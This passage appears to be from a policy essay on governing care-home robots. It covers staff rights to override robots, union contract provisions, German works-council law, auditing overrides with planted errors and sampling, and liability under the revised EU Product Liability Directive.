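| Order of routine visits | Robot | Care worker | Care worker | Home, unless she had time to choose and chose carelessly |
| Alarm threshold | Maker | Nurse in charge, with the resident | Nurse in charge | Home, or maker if the default is unsafe |
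| Letting a remote operator steer | Robot or care worker | Resident and care worker | Either of them | Operator's employer |
| Installing a software update | Maker | Manager, after a test | Nurse in charge | Maker for faults, home for skipping the test |
| Cutting a night post | Manager | Owner | Regulator, or union if the contract allows | Owner |

Whoever is accountable for a decision has to explain it to the resident and her family and correct anything that went wrong. The robot makes two of the nine decisions in the table, one of them only because a nurse approved the rule beforehand. A resident with dementia may need support to make her decisions, but the table still lists her as a decision-maker.

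The home should check the table against the actual rota. The column for stopping something lists "care worker" five times, including the row she shares with the remote operator. At three in the morning, all five may be the same woman, and she may be busy changing a resident. If she can't reach a stop button from the resident's room, nobody can stop the robot.

### Refusing a robot without paying for it

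The next rule is that any care worker on duty may refuse, change or stop anything the robot does to or for a resident without asking permission, and tell a supervisor afterwards. Otherwise, a frightened man could be left hanging in a sling while the worker looks for a manager. In a 2024 survey of 2,300 members of a nurses' union, described in Healthcare Brew's *Nurses are setting rules about AI in their contracts*, 29 per cent of respondents said they could not override AI with their own judgement. Union members who answer such a survey may be unusually worried about AI, but an employer can easily check its own robots by having someone on each shift try to stop them. Switching off every sensor on the floor should be an exception that requires a second person, because it affects residents the worker isn't looking at.

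A nurse who overrides a robot also needs protection afterwards. The University of California keeps its right to discipline nurses, and they can challenge its use of management rights only if it violates an express written provision. If it punished a nurse for ignoring a robot, she would have to argue under the technology article that the punishment limited her clinical judgement. It would be safer to state plainly that nobody will face discipline, a worse rota or a poor appraisal for overriding a robot in good faith, even if the robot was right. Good faith can mean that the nurse acted for the resident's sake and noted her reason when she had a moment. It wouldn't cover somebody who stops the robot every night for their own convenience.

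An employer can still discourage overrides by counting them. The Kaiser agreement only requires the employer to inform the union about new AI that monitors productivity or performance. 1199SEIU's *Technology, Artificial Intelligence, and Automation* (2025), a bargaining proposal at the hospital group Kaleida Health, would stop the employer from using AI "solely" to monitor or discipline staff. It would still allow a medicine robot to count the cups staff reject, because monitoring isn't the robot's only purpose. A better rule would bar managers from using individual override or approval counts in appraisals, pay or rotas. Without the ban on using approval counts, a manager could reward the staff who tap "approve" fastest.

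German works councils, which employees elect to represent them, have a stronger legal position. Under section 87 of the Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the council's agreement to introduce technology designed to monitor staff behaviour or performance. The courts apply this to any device capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends, so a robot that logs which worker rejected which cup would normally qualify. If the council and employer can't agree, a conciliation board decides. The council can therefore insist that managers never see individual counts. But in 2024 a Hamburg court refused to stop staff from using ChatGPT through private accounts, because the employer couldn't see the data. The council's power depends on monitoring, so a robot that ignored residents' wishes but kept no data on staff could fall outside this part of the act. The act also excludes church-run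 charities, which operate many German care homes and have their own system of staff representation.

No study seems to have tested whether any of these protections makes staff more willing to correct a robot, or residents safer.

### Time to check, and practice without the robot

Neither the University of California's technology article nor Kaiser's gives nurses a minimum time to review what a machine proposes. Employers could set one for each task in the table. The medication round would get the full hour that proper checks take, during which the nurse wouldn't have to answer call bells. This would prevent the home from recording a hurried tap as a decision. If the hour isn't available, the home should postpone tasks that can safely wait or call in help.

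The handset could also have a third button, "not checked", for proposals that can't wait. The robot would go ahead, but the record would show that the worker had no time to review the proposal. A manager who sees the button used forty times a week would know there is a staffing problem. For medicines or lifting, going ahead unchecked would be too dangerous, so the button should call for help instead.

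Contracts provide for training more often than they provide time for it. A University of California nurse who can't finish training because patients need her may ask for help but isn't guaranteed to get it. Training should cover working without the machine. At a public meeting reported by Maher, the president of New York's nurses' union asked, "What if the machines stop working?" When Hurricane Helene cut power to Mission Hospital in North Carolina for several days in 2024, staff kept patients' records on paper. A care home could run one night a month without the robot and with an extra worker on duty, and have everyone practise lowering a person by hand from a stopped lift. The monthly interval is a guess, since no trial has tested how often staff who use care robots need to practise.

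### Before the purchase and after the trial

Consultation before purchase prevents expensive mistakes that ward staff could have pointed out, such as a lifting robot too big for some of the rooms. At the University of California, nurses' representatives have the right to help select, design and validate new technology that affects nursing, but they only make recommendations. The Kaleida proposal would give unions 120 days' notice before a purchase "when practicable", but would leave the decision to buy with the employer. German law requires employers to consult the works council while planning new equipment or the use of AI, and treats an outside expert as necessary when the council has to assess AI.

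Mission's nurses got much more in 2024. Their contract bars the hospital from using AI without the union's approval, according to their union.

Hotel and casino workers have bargained mainly over notice, retraining and severance pay. The Culinary Union's 2023 contracts in Las Vegas give workers who lose their jobs to technology $2,000 for each year of service. Severance pay makes it more expensive to replace a waiter with a robot, but it doesn't give waiters the right to overrule the robots they work with.

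A trial needs an end date, and the employer should remove the robot on that date unless it can show that the robot met targets set beforehand. Otherwise a temporary tool can become permanent without anyone deciding to keep it, as the Montefiore nurses believe happened there. Japan already requires measurements before and after its trials for reduced staffing. A care home could also measure falls, residents' refusals and the time staff spend attending to the robot, and let staff and residents comment before the manager decides.

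### How to audit the last word

The robot's log should record what it proposed, what information the worker had on the screen, what she did and how long she took. It should also distinguish a person's approval from a countdown that ran out, and record when a remote operator took over. This prevents the home from changing its account of a decision to suit itself after an accident. Workers also need their own record. National Nurses United tells members to fill in a form when they object to a technology, for instance because nobody has trained them to use it. The form shows that the employer had a warning before anyone was hurt.

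A low override rate can come from good advice or from a lack of checking. To find out which, the home can have a nurse review a random sample of approved proposals without telling her what her colleagues decided. It can also plant known errors in practice rounds. Suppose three homes each override 1 per cent of proposals, with these invented results.

| Home | Wrong proposals among 300 approved | Planted errors caught | Likely explanation |
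|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 18 of 20 | Good advice and real review |
| B | 12 | 5 of 20 | Poor advice and little review |
| C | 0 | 5 of 20 | Good advice and little review |

Home B needs to act at once. Home C is harder to deal with because nothing has gone wrong yet, but its residents are safe only while the robot stays reliable.

If a review finds no errors among 300 approvals, the true error rate could still be about 1 per cent. A team that catches 14 of 20 planted errors could have a true catch rate between 48 and 85 per cent, so the home should repeat the test and pool the results. It should also review a sample of refusals, since staff who reject everything would catch every planted error.

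A colleague can test whether staff notice a missing alert by lying in the bed of an empty room with the sensor off, getting up and timing how long someone takes to come. Staff should know that such tests happen but not when. Airports run a similar test by inserting pictures of fake weapons into X-ray images of luggage, but nobody appears to have tested whether the method keeps care workers alert.

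The audit could break the rule against rating workers, because on many nights only one person is on duty and the shift's result shows how she did. The home can report results by month and have someone who doesn't manage the staff keep the names. It should still tell each worker privately which errors she missed.

### Who answers for harm

In most legal systems, an employer has to compensate people whom its staff injure through carelessness at work. It is also liable for its own failings, such as a rota that made checking impossible. Where state law requires it, the University of California has to defend and indemnify a nurse who is sued over her work. This protects her in the lawsuit, but a regulator that blames her could still take away her licence. An employer that wants staff to use their judgement could also promise to pay for their defence before the regulator.

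For the maker, the main change is the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026. It covers products placed on the market after that date and makes manufacturers liable for injuries from defective products even if they weren't careless. Software, including AI, now clearly counts as a product. The maker also remains liable for defects caused after the sale by updates it controls. A court can presume a defect if the robot's complexity makes it excessively difficult for an injured person to prove one and she shows that a defect is likely.

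The directive also makes it harder for a maker to use a nurse as a moral crumple zone. If a defect and somebody else's mistake together injure a resident, that mistake doesn't reduce the maker's liability to the resident. If a defective robot puts the wrong tablet in the cup and a nurse taps "approve", the maker is still liable, although it may be able to recover part of the money from the home. A contract with the home can't exclude the maker's liability to the resident either.

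The dizzy man in room 9 would have a weaker claim against the maker, because the robot gave him what his doctor had prescribed. He could argue that a machine that won't let a nurse withhold a single tablet is defective by design, but his better claim is probably against the home, which gave her 30 seconds. The home could also become liable as a manufacturer if it substantially modified the robot, for instance by connecting it to bed sensors in a way the maker hadn't planned. Robots already on the market stay under the 1985 rules, which leave the status of software unclear.

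The directive covers digital services that a product needs in order to work, but not services in general, so courts will have to decide whether it covers a person steering a robot from another country. If a careless operator harms a resident, the resident can usually sue the operator's employer under ordinary negligence law, but may have to do so abroad. A care home should buy such a service only if the supplier accepts liability in the contract, carries insurance and agrees to hand over the logs after an accident.

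### What employers object to

Review time costs money. If a home runs three medication rounds a day and proper checks add 45 minutes to each, it needs about 820 more hours of nursing a year, or nearly half a full-time post. The robot may save more time than that by filling the cups. If it doesn't, it could save the home money only if staff skipped the checks, and the manager should know this before buying. The home can also stop requiring staff to approve linen runs and use that time for medicines.

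Employers also worry about delay. Kochan, Kelly and Minster (2026), in *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI*, observed the talks at Kaiser, where managers wanted to adopt AI quickly. The managers doubted that they could involve workers from the start, because some plans were confidential and departments made many technology decisions separately. But both sides recognised that leaving workers out often causes delays. They agreed on a task force of five managers and five union representatives for large projects, while more than 3,500 existing teams of staff and managers suggest ideas locally. This has not been shown to save time, as members ratified the contracts only in April 2026. Kochan had also presented both sides with his own plan for involving workers before the talks. The concern about secrecy is easier to address, since a few staff representatives can sign a confidentiality agreement.

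The most serious objection is that staff could block improvements. A union with a veto like the one at Mission could keep out a sensor that would get help to residents sooner after a fall, and residents would have no say in that decision. A right to override a robot at the bedside doesn't carry this risk, because the employer can still buy the robot. For purchases, a right to delay seems better than a permanent veto. Staff could demand a trial, and an independent arbitrator could decide if the two sides still disagreed afterwards. Residents or their representatives should also be able to put their case to the arbitrator, since they may want a robot that staff dislike, or dislike one that staff want.
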